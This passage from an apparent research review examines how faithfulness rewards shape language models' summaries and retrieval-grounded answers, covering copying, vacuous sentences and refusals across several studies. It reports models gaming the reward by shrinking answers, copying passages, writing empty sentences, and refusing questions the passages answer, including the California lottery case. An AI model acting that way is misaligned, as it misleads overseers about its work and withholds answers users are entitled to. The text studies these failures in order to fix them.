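| Average length | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| Copy coverage | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Copy density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

Copying increased only a little. Coverage rose, but density stayed below 1, so the models were using more of the article's vocabulary without lifting long passages. (Roit and colleagues located copied fragments with a different program, so their densities are not comparable with those from other studies.)

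One explanation is that the reward penalizes unsupported summaries far more than faithful rewrites. In theory, the best policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by P raised to the power (1 − α)/α, which is 9 when α = 0.1. With the invented estimates from the bridge example, 0.99 for the copied sentence and 0.90 for the rewrite, training would favor the copy by a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. But it would favor the rewrite over an unsupported summary with P = 0.1 by a factor of 9⁹, or nearly 400 million. A model trained on XSum rarely copies sentences to begin with, so a factor of 2.4 would not make copying common.

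The summaries became shorter and less detailed. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the checker's verdict on a summary changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a cause. One summary no longer mentioned that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter". In 13 cases the wording became vaguer. For example, a summary about astronauts changed from "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth".

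Most of this pruning was probably an improvement. Human raters judged that 78% of the summaries from the version with the weaker penalty covered the important information, up from 62%. In a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, the reward led to a collapse, and in one run the summaries shrank to half the length of the targets. Roit and colleagues regarded this as reward hacking. They suggest that larger models are less prone to it, partly because the starting model in the KL penalty is also larger and gives low probability to uninformative summaries.

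The checker was also far more lenient than human raters. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the version with the weaker penalty, while the raters found 56.6% supported. When the researchers examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected, 28 had small additions, such as names, numbers or job titles, that were not in the article. The checker had accepted most of them, so the reward did not discourage these additions.

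Roit and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison at equal copying, although they did not compare their models with a control curve. FactPegasus, another system for faithful summaries, had slightly higher coverage than a small model trained on the entailment reward (0.78 against 0.76) and wrote summaries of about the same length. The entailment-trained model scored higher on Q², a question-answering score not used in its training (46.7 against 42.7). More copying does not explain this difference, but the reward may not account for all of it either, because the two systems started from different pretrained models.

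### Grounding leaderboards since 2025

Recent leaderboards do more to prevent thin answers than to prevent copying. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Three language models acted as judges, and each failed any response with even one unsupported claim. Under that rule alone, a model can do well by saying almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this response, even though the response gives no reasons.

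The three judges therefore also rate whether each response adequately addresses the request, and a response that all three rate inadequate counts as inaccurate. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental into first place. Its score fell from 85.6% to 83.6%, while that of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the previous leader, fell from 85.8% to 82.9%.

The extra check catches only some thin answers. On 450 test responses, the individual judges agreed with human labels 67% to 70% of the time, and the reported error rates imply that always choosing the more common label would have matched about 67% of them. Requiring all three judges to agree before disqualifying an answer protects good answers but lets more poor ones through. A passage copied from the document passes both checks if it answers the request. That is reasonable when someone asks which economists a text mentions, but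 less so when they ask for a summary or a rewrite.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025) kept the requests and the check for thin answers but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It acknowledges that models can "hack" faithfulness scores with short, evasive responses, but its scoring rules include no measure of copying. It also gave the judges new instructions, which may have made copying more attractive. GPT-5's rejection rate for responses that people considered fully supported rose from about 7% with the old instructions to 27% with the new ones. The Google team did not report whether the rejected responses were mostly rewrites. If they were, a model could avoid many of these rejections by quoting.

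To account for summaries that say little, Vectara filtered very short responses out of its older leaderboard and listed each model's average summary length and answer rate (the share of articles it summarized) next to its hallucination rate. In the August 2025 results, short summaries did not always score well. Flan-T5-large averaged 21 words and hallucinated in 18.3% of summaries, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting averaged 96 words and hallucinated in 1.4%.

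The newer test has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara still excludes refusals from the hallucination rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining difficult articles. To guard against this, the company reports answer rates and limited its main chart to models that answered at least 95% of the time. The 20% limit on summary length does little to discourage copying from the longest articles, because a model could copy 6,400 tokens without exceeding it.

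In the first results, from late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Perhaps the stronger model drew more inferences of its own, which the prompt forbids, or perhaps the smaller one stayed closer to the articles' wording. Vectara reports neither coverage nor density, so its results don't show whether either explanation is right. It did publish the summaries behind the older leaderboard, which anyone could use to check whether the models with the lowest hallucination rates also copied the most.

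## Reinforcement learning on retrieval-grounded answers

Roit and colleagues trained summarizers on an entailment reward and saw only a small increase in copying, but their models rarely copied to begin with. Search engines and assistants often fetch passages related to a user's question and have a language model write an answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Models copy a good deal in this setting even before faithfulness training. In October 2026, Pham and colleagues showed how much further a faithfulness reward can increase this copying.

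They used Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The 3,689 training questions came from two collections, ASQA and RAGTruth. ASQA's factual questions can be read in more than one way, so a good answer has to cover several readings. The researchers tested the models on other questions from these two collections and on three collections left out of training: ClapNQ, ELI5 (questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations) and ExpertQA (questions written by specialists). Each question came with one to five passages.

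Each answer's reward was the share of its sentences that a checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, rated at least 50% likely to be supported by the passages. The researchers used the strict count described earlier to classify sentences as copied or authored. An answer's copy share is the percentage of its words inside matching runs of at least five words.

The prompt told the models to answer "in your own words", so copying whole sentences violated the instructions. It also told them to say so if the passages did not contain the answer, which made refusing acceptable.

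### Copied sentences really are more accurate

Before training, the researchers sampled eight answers per question from each model on every collection except ExpertQA, which they added later. The checker rejected sentences the models wrote themselves 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as sentences they copied, depending on the collection. The gap was widest on ELI5, where it rejected 23.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences and 3.0% of its copied ones.

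A checker biased toward familiar wording could produce such a gap, but the gap also appears in human labels. In 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth's model responses, people marked errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. Even a perfect checker would therefore leave an incentive to copy, because it would reward copied sentences more often as long as models make more mistakes in sentences they write themselves.

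Copying also increases without training if a developer selects answers by this reward. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of the eight answers to each question, the copy share rose for every model and collection.

### Training on the share of supported sentences

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the reward, using GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with one of two penalties, or DPO. The table shows the results on ASQA. Exact match is the share of ASQA's short target answers that appear in the model's answer. The vacuous column gives the percentage of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, meaning that the checker accepts them when it receives only the question. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

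| Training | Reward | Exact match | Copy share | Words | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 16.9 |
| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 6.1 | 21.5 |

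Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum but made the answers much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and by the end 81% of them contained no authored sentence. A 14-word answer has little room for the several readings of an ASQA question, which probably accounts for much of the fall in exact match.

The few authored sentences that remained scored better than before. A second checker, which the researchers had not used in training, judged 96.1% of them to be supported, up from 82.5%.

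Llama-3.1-8B reached an even higher reward, 99.8, with almost no copying. Its copy share fell from 45.5 to 4.6, and its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its exact match was 0.5. Copying is therefore only one way to exploit this reward, and a developer who checked only for copying would have missed the worse failure.

### Why the penalties led to refusals

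The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. This is probably because refusals were well rewarded and the penalty mainly discourages behavior that is unfamiliar to the original model, which already declined 6.1% of questions. On ELI5 and ExpertQA, where the passages often lack the answer, the two Qwen models trained this way declined between 44% and 76% of questions. The Llama models copied more but didn't refuse more.

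Pham and colleagues tried only GRPO's default penalty strength, β = 0.04. They argue that no other value would help, because a stronger penalty holds back good and bad changes alike. That is correct for the theoretical optimum, but a real run stops well short of it, so another strength might have given a better compromise.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the copy share c from the reward R:

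R − λc

The researchers set λ to the difference between the support rates of copied and authored sentences on the training questions, which was 0.071 for Qwen3.5-9B. They intended copying to earn no more reward than writing. On ASQA, however, the gap was larger, as the checker rejected 15.3% of the original model's authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. At those rates, an answer made only of authored sentences would earn about 0.85 on average, and a fully copied one would earn 0.96 − 0.07 = 0.89. A refusal copies nothing, so it earns 1 if the checker accepts it. The checker must have accepted most refusals, because the average reward reached 92.0 while the model was declining 64.5% of questions.

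Many of those refusals were wrong. Across all models and collections, 47.2% of refusals after training with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered, compared with about 15% for the untrained models. One ClapNQ question was about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and its passage stated that the state does not tax California Lottery winnings. After training with either penalty, Qwen3.5-4B replied that the passages did not contain the answer.

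DPO led to fewer refusals but more copying. In a variant, the researchers used only pairs of answers whose copy shares differed by at most two percentage points, and copying still rose from 38.8 to 44.9. A plausible cause is that the checker accepted close paraphrases more often. It accepted 91.4% of authored sentences in the third closest to the passages' wording, but 74.8% in the third furthest from it. Training a model to prefer better-supported answers would then move it toward the source wording, even if the answers in each pair copied equally. This was a single run, so the six-point rise may partly be due to chance.

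### Authored-Sentence Credit

The method that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both what earns a reward and how training distributes it. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It is not copied.
- It is not vacuous, meaning that the checker does not accept it from the question alone.
- The checker gives it a probability p above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

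A sentence that fails any test earns zero. The credit for the others is

credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5) = 1 + log₂(p)

This rises from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 1. A sentence with p = 0.6 scores 0.26 and one with p = 0.9 scores 0.85, whereas both count as fully supported under the original reward.

ASC also changes the advantage. Ordinary GRPO computes one advantage per answer and applies it to every token, which *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes as a fundamental failure of credit assignment. ASC computes one advantage per sentence by subtracting the average credit of all sentences in all answers to that question from the sentence's credit, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of those credits.

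Suppose the passage is the footbridge article from the first section and the question is "What should walkers know about the Mill Lane footbridge closure?" The model samples two three-sentence answers. The checker's probabilities below are invented.

| Sentence | p | ASC credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: the article's first sentence, copied | 0.99 | 0 | +1 | −0.96 |
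| Answer 1: "The Mill Lane footbridge is closed." | 0.98 | 0 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Answer 1: "Repairs should last about a month and a half." | 0.90 | 0.85 | +1 | +1.06 |
| Answer 2: "Two of the bridge's supports have corroded." | 0.99 | 0.99 | −1 | +1.39 |
| Answer 2: "Anyone on foot can use Station Road instead." | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1 | +0.43 |
| Answer 2: "The council will replace the bridge next year." | 0.05 | 0 | −1 | −0.96 |

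In the two-answer example from the first section, the original reward is 1 for the first answer and 2/3 for the second. GRPO therefore reinforces the copied sentence and the one that only restates the question, and makes the second answer's two useful sentences less probable. Dropping the invented claim about next year would raise the second answer's reward to 1, so the model can also increase its reward by writing less.

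With ASC, the six credits average 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The copied sentence, the restated question and the invented claim all get the lowest advantage, and the three useful sentences get positive advantages. In any group of answers, a sentence that fails a test gets zero, the lowest possible credit, so it always ranks last, and training makes it less probable whenever another sentence in the group earns credit. Refusals usually fail too. The question does not contain its own answer, so a checker given only the question will often accept the claim that the answer is missing.

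### Does GRPO favor copied sentences?

Pham and colleagues argue that GRPO's answer-level advantage makes copying worse. To test this, they calculated whether GRPO would make each sentence in the untrained models' samples more or less probable. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, 72.0% of the copied ones would become more probable, as would 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 75.5% of the grounded ones (authored, informative and supported).

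These figures show that GRPO barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones. Grounded sentences were favored slightly more often, so the figures don't explain why copying nearly doubled. The counts include only the direction of each push, not its size, and cover only the start of training. The balance may shift toward copying as answers get shorter, because a one-sentence answer is safest if that sentence is a copy.

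The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B with one part of ASC changed at a time, which gives more direct evidence. The table shows averages over the five collections. The authored error rate is the share of authored sentences that a separate judge model, Gemma-4-31B, labeled unsupported.

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous |
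|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| ASC without the copy test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| ASC without the vacuity test | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| ASC with one advantage per answer | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| ASC with all-or-nothing credit | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| Sentence-level advantage, all supported sentences earn credit | 3.1 | 2.2 | 30.9 | 25.7 |

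With the copy test, copying stayed below its original level even when every token in an answer got the same advantage. It rose above that level without the test, despite the sentence-level advantage. Copying therefore depends more on what earns credit than on how training distributes it. The sentence-level advantage seems to help mainly with accuracy. *CoRT* applies a similar idea to answers scored against a rubric, giving different weights to different tokens in the same answer.

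Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The two ASC runs on Qwen3.5-9B differed only in random seed, yet their authored error rates on ASQA were 4.5% and 3.4%. All-or-nothing credit raised the error rate by only 0.3 to 0.7 points, although it did so on all five collections.

### How much better the answers became

ASC lowered the authored error rate in all 20 combinations of model and collection, by a median of 38%. It also raised the number of supported authored sentences in all 20, by a median of 46%. The averages for each model before and after training were as follows.

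| Model | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% | 4.9% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% | 5.3% → 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% | 4.7% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% | 4.3% → 2.5% |

Whole answers did not become less accurate when authored sentences replaced copied ones, even though authored sentences fail more often. The share of unsupported sentences, copied and authored together, fell in 18 of the 20 combinations and did not rise significantly in the other two.

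The absolute error rates depend heavily on the evaluator. Gemma counted a sentence as an error only when it rejected the sentence with near certainty, a rule the researchers chose to fit human labels. On ELI5, it marked 6.0% of the untrained Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences as unsupported, while a second checker, MiniCheck-Flan-T5, marked 29.1%. After ASC, these rates fell to 3.4% and 21.2%. A third checker, AlignScore, showed essentially no change in this case but an improvement in the other 19.

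Human annotators also found a gain, but a smaller one. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they labeled one random authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a reduction of about a quarter. Gemma's figures for the same model and collection work out to a 38% reduction.

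The 46% increase also overstates what a reader gains, because some of the new authored sentences replace copied ones that were just as informative. On the three collections with reference answers, the share of the reference's key points that an answer conveyed, as judged by Gemma, rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%.

Comparisons of whole answers suggest little change in overall quality. Counting ties as half, the ASC answer's win rate against the original was 51.0% with Gemma as the judge and 49.1% with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Mistral had shown a bias toward copied text in an earlier test, where it chose a quotation over a paraphrase of the same content 62.9% of the time. The human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied. If either answer were equally likely to win each of the 34 untied pairs, a split at least this uneven would occur about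 one time in eight.

### Comparison with the other rewards

The simpler sentence-level reward, which gives every supported sentence full credit, had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models. On Llama-3.2-3B, its rate was 14.7%, compared with 16.1% for ASC. Pham and colleagues nevertheless rank ASC first because they disqualify any result obtained through a shortcut, which they define as a rise of more than three points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a drop in length below 85% of the original.

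The simpler reward raised the copy share by a median of 3.8 points, so it often only just exceeded the three-point limit. Under that limit, ASC had the lowest error rate among the qualifying methods in 18 of 20 combinations. Under a ten-point limit, it did so in only 8. A comparison that counts both accuracy and content does not depend on the limit. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no other method had both a lower error rate than ASC and at least as many supported authored sentences.

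On the original reward, an ordinary faithfulness score, GRPO with a KL penalty averaged 92.7, the simpler sentence-level reward 92.2 and ASC 90.6. Yet each judge preferred ASC's answers to those from GRPO with a KL penalty about 56% of the time.

### Errors in the copy test and other weaknesses

The copy test compares only strings of words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The graded credit may encourage close paraphrase, because the checker tends to give it higher probabilities. A model could learn to change just enough words to stay below the threshold. Pham and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. The sentences that ASC-trained models wrote themselves were about as close to the passages as those the original models wrote, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. Longer training or a more capable model might still produce this behavior.

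The test can also count an ordinary sentence as copied. After GRPO training with a KL penalty, Llama-3.2-3B was asked what kind of series *Game of Thrones* is and answered, "Game of Thrones is a fantasy series." The first five of these seven words also occur in one of the passages, in a sentence about a board game based on the novels, so the test counts the answer as copied even though no passage contains the whole sentence. This error is most likely in short, direct answers that begin with a long name.

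None of the three tests measures whether a sentence answers the question. In the California lottery example, the ASC-trained Qwen3.5-4B correctly explained the state and federal tax rules, then added a sentence about annuities and 30 annual payments. That sentence earns credit because it is supported and mostly in the model's own words, but it is irrelevant to the tax rate. The same answer also shows the method's benefit. Its first sentence distinguishes California winnings, which the state does not tax, from winnings in other jurisdictions, which it does. The original model wrote that California does not tax lottery winnings and had to qualify this in the next sentence.

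A more serious problem is that ASC discourages justified refusals. The original models refused mostly when the passages did not answer the question. After ASC training, the models answered most of these questions anyway. Gemma compared the new answer with the original refusal on 181 of them, and the new answer won only 32.3% of the time. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for appropriate refusals. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) did this using GRPO, with rewards for correct answers, citations and the quality of refusals.

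The experiments also covered only models up to 9 billion parameters, with one training run per model for each competing method. Larger models make fewer errors when they write in their own words, which should reduce the reward advantage of copying, but nobody has measured this.

### Related experiments in 2026

No one seems to have replicated these experiments yet, but a separate study found similar behavior under a different reward. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models with GRPO and a related method, rewarding easily computed measures of word overlap in place of the qualities that automatic judges score. Rewarding overlap with the passages encourages copying more directly than a checker does. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the answers stated by models trained with the study's own training program were correct 21% of the time, down from 51% before training.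 A judge without access to the correct answers would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful.

Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer, but not when the model stated its answer first and then copied. The copying also occurred with research papers published after the models' training cutoffs, so the copied text came from the input rather than from memorized training data.

Nagori also found that another safeguard, a format penalty commonly used against reward hacking, increased copying. In a controlled comparison with six random seeds, adding the penalty led to a copy rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for cleaning the text without it. RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic score for retrieval-grounded answers, returned no result for 28% to 41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% before training. Averaging only the scored answers therefore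 hides part of the problem.

Other researchers have changed the reward without penalizing all copying. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) rewards a correct final answer and adds a bonus when the model's reasoning shares word sequences with the relevant passages. Copying everything would also earn that bonus, so the method subtracts a penalty for overlap with irrelevant passages. This requires training data that mark which passages are relevant, and the model can still copy those passages at length.

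*CTRL-RAG* (2026) rewards an answer according to how much the supporting documents raise its probability under the model. A vacuous sentence should receive little reward, because it is already probable without the documents. A copied sentence would probably receive a large reward, since a passage makes its own wording much more likely. This part of the reward may therefore discourage vacuous answers more effectively than copying.

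Pham and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary faithfulness rewards are not enough for applications that need verbatim quotations, although their paper claims they are. Plain GRPO produced many quotations, but exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6, so the quoted sentences often left out what the question asked for. The reward also needs to favor choosing the right passage and quoting enough of it.

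## Training models to copy on purpose

Some researchers train models to copy more because exact quotations preserve the source's wording and are easy to verify. A program can confirm a quotation by searching the passage for it, without relying on a checker's estimate. A reader only has to find the sentence and make sure the surrounding text doesn't change its meaning.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured both advantages. They had GPT-4 answer questions mostly in quotations, then rewrite each answer as a paraphrase and as a shorter, freer version. Human annotators who checked the citations took over 40% longer on a paraphrased sentence than on a quoted one. In the quoted answers, 3 of the 1,383 sampled citations supported nothing in their sentence, compared with 23 of 998 in the shorter rewrites. All three failed quotations were missing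 context. One, in an answer about India's constitution, repeated a statement that the source had listed in an exam question for students to judge right or wrong.

A system can make its answers easy to check without copying source text into them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw three relevant paragraphs next to each answer worked faster than people who had the whole article, with comparable accuracy. Explanations written by a language model also saved time, but people who relied on them missed more errors.

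Making answers easy to check helps only the readers who check them. In a user study from *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), hover and click rates on references were below 25% on every platform, although most participants were satisfied with the answers.

Another argument for copying applies even if nobody checks the answer. A model may answer from what it learned in training even when the passages contradict it, and a model that copies is less likely to do this. Long and colleagues illustrate the danger with rare diseases, where a clinician may not know enough to notice that an answer departs from the passages.

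### CopyPasteLLM

Long and colleagues, who presented their work at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, began with RAGTruth. For 839 of its questions, it has answers from six models in which people had marked the hallucinated words. Models with higher copy coverage and density had fewer of these words. The researchers then wrote three prompting methods that increase copying:

- CP-Order has a model extract relevant sentences and put them in a sensible order, adding nothing.
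- CP-Link also lets the model write transitions of up to 15 words between the sentences.
- CP-Refine uses a writer and a reviewer, both language models. The writer revises the answer up to five times to raise its copying score, while the reviewer also comments on faithfulness and relevance.

To train CopyPasteLLM, they collected six responses to each of 365 questions, one from each of three copying methods and three from ordinary prompts. They filtered out weak responses and had a language model rank the rest. They then added the correct answer to the best copying response and wrong answers to the other copying responses, a step they call answer stamping. They paired the best copying response with each remaining response, giving up to five pairs per question, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the best copying response in each pair.

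The main tests use passages with deliberately false information, and the correct answer is the one that agrees with the passage. FaithEval has science questions of this kind. ConFiQA has questions about a single altered fact, multi-step questions with one altered fact, and multi-step questions with every step altered. The table gives accuracy for versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Training examples | FaithEval | ConFiQA, single fact | ConFiQA, one step altered | ConFiQA, all steps altered |
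|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-DPO | 18,000 | 80.2% | 88.9% | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| Canoe | 10,000 | 71.4% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 64.5% |
| ParamMute | 32,580 | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| CopyPasteLLM | 365 | 92.8% | 83.6% | 80.9% | 86.8% |

A high score here means the model accepts false passages. That is desirable in medicine only if the passages are more reliable than the model's own knowledge. Long and colleagues warn that their method can reproduce errors in the source. When the passages were accurate, CopyPasteLLM also improved average accuracy from 90.3% to 95.7% across three base models and four sets of unaltered questions.

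The gain was smaller when the passages did not state the answer clearly, because a model can't quote a conclusion that no passage contains. On biomedical questions where experts had agreed at once, CopyPasteLLM based on Llama-3-8B scored 86.9%, compared with 75.5% for the original model prompted to answer strictly from the passage. On questions that the experts had to discuss, the scores were 51.3% and 48.9%, and the version based on Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than its original.

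### Does the copying cause the improvement?

A checker's preference for copied wording can't affect the accuracy figures in the table, because the model answers each multiple-choice question with a single letter. CopyPasteLLM's lead on FaithEval still comes partly from training on that benchmark, which supplied 241 of its 365 training questions. The test used the other 759 FaithEval questions. Context-DPO trained on ConFiQA and was ahead there. ParamMute is a fairer comparison on ConFiQA, because neither it nor CopyPasteLLM had trained on that benchmark. CopyPasteLLM was more accurate than ParamMute by 5 to 9 points.

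The evidence that the prompts improve faithfulness is weaker, because it comes from automatic scorers. With Llama-3.1-8B, CP-Order averaged 91.4 on two checkers, MiniCheck and AlignScore, while a prompt that asked for citations averaged 77.4. Pham and colleagues showed that such checkers favor copied sentences. But human annotators favor them too, so some of the improvement is probably real, though we can't tell how much from these scores.

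The RAGTruth correlation comes from human labels, but it is based on only six models, and those that copied more may also have been more careful in other ways. Comparing sentences from the same model removes that problem, but models may still copy when a passage answers the question directly and write their own sentences when it doesn't.

A better test varies the amount of copying while keeping the model and sources fixed. When Dreyer and colleagues did this for summaries, people judged fewer sentences faithful as copying decreased. Worledge and colleagues did a similar test with rewritten answers, and citation failures rose from 0.2% in the quoted answers to 2.3% in the shorter ones. Copying therefore seems to prevent errors, although the effect was small for GPT-4.

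Long and colleagues also trained a variant of CopyPasteLLM using only ordinary responses, not high-copying ones, to form the pairs. The full version did better on all three parts of ConFiQA, averaged over eight random seeds. This suggests that the copied responses helped, but they may not be the only difference between the two versions. In the published procedure, only copying responses receive wrong answers, so removing them would also remove every pair that teaches the model to reject a wrong answer.

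When the researchers kept the copying responses but omitted answer stamping, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Much of CopyPasteLLM's improvement may therefore come from learning to choose the answer that the passages support.

More copying doesn't guarantee better answers. CoCoLex, a method that favors copying while the model writes, had a copy coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50. With Llama-3-8B, its step-by-step responses to FaithEval contained the expected answer 17.9% of the time. CopyPasteLLM reached 37.2% with a coverage of 0.84, and Context-DPO reached 36.7% with a coverage of 0.63.

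### What quotation costs readers

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found an early sign that copying might make answers less useful. They put 1,450 queries to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. Annotators rated how useful the answers seemed and checked citation precision, the share of citations that supported their sentences. The researchers used BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, to estimate how closely the answers followed the cited text.

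| Search engine, early 2023 | Citation precision | BLEU | Perceived utility (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Precision and utility had a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggested that copying was the reason, because a citation supports text copied from its source, but that text may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

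Four systems are too few to establish this explanation. The correlation between similarity to the sources and precision is 0.80, but it drops to about −0.4 without Bing Chat. The utility ratings also differed by less than 0.3 points.

The newer study by Worledge and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it compares different versions of the same answer. When a quoted answer failed to get the top rating for usefulness, the shorter rewrite got it 89.6% of the time. The quoted answers fell short for different reasons depending on the question. Length was a problem in 80% of the weak quoted answers to medical questions. In explanations meant for third-graders, the usual problem was unsuitable language, such as "bicameral" and "synodical" in an account of how the Episcopal Church is governed. When a question required combining facts, the quoted answer often gave the facts without the conclusion.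 For example, when the question was whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer identified an Argentine and a British director but didn't say "no."

However, freer answers were harder to trust. When GPT-4 wrote without sources and another program found citations afterward, the citations fully supported only 43.4% of sentences. Annotators also needed up to three times as long to check one of these sentences as to check a quotation.

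Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation when errors would have serious consequences and the source text is already usable. A lawyer looking for passages in case files needs the exact words, and a clinician reading a patient's history may too. A patient who wants the same history explained in plain language needs a rewrite, but a system could show the supporting quotation beside it so that the patient can check the explanation. Copyright can also limit how much of a published work a system may reproduce.

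### Rewarding overlap with relevant evidence

Another approach rewards a model for using the right part of its input. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues gave seven models that write out their reasoning before they answer arithmetic problems whose facts were scattered through long, mostly irrelevant text. All seven copied more into their reasoning as the text grew. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, the share of three-token sequences in its reasoning that also occurred in the prompt rose from 41.5% with 8,000 tokens of text to 70.8% with 64,000.

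Heavy copying was associated with failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55% to 64% of the longest problems when less than 40% of the ten-token sequences in its output came from the prompt. With more copying, its accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero. The drop also appeared among problems with the same number of steps, so harder problems do not explain it. But a model may copy because it has already failed to find the relevant facts, and the copying then uses up the tokens it needs to finish. In another task, a model asked to name the three most frequent words in a long text copied the text until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens, without giving an answer.

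What the models copied also mattered. For most of them, correct solutions overlapped more selectively with the relevant facts. The researchers therefore designed GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward):

R = A + 0.1 · E − 0.3 · D

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. E is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that occur in the passages marked as evidence. D is the share that occur only in the rest of the prompt.

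A copied span scores well if it comes from the evidence, as these invented cases show:

| Reasoning and answer | E | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no overlap with the prompt | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Correct, copied entirely from the evidence | 1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Correct, half evidence and half irrelevant text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, copied entirely from the evidence | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The bonus is small, but the training method, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. If all of them are correct, the accuracy term cancels out and only the overlap terms determine which answers become more probable. E also counts an evidence sentence again each time the model repeats it. Such copying may be harmless in the reasoning, where it works like taking notes, but it would be a problem in an answer meant to be in the model's own words.

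GEAR reduced copying overall, probably because most of the prompt was irrelevant and the penalty applied to it. On Ruler, a test of finding information in long texts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's overlap with the prompt fell to 27.0%, compared with 35.7% after training for accuracy alone. Its reasoning also became shorter. With the evidence bonus but no penalty, overlap was 36.6% and the reasoning was about twice as long as with the accuracy reward.

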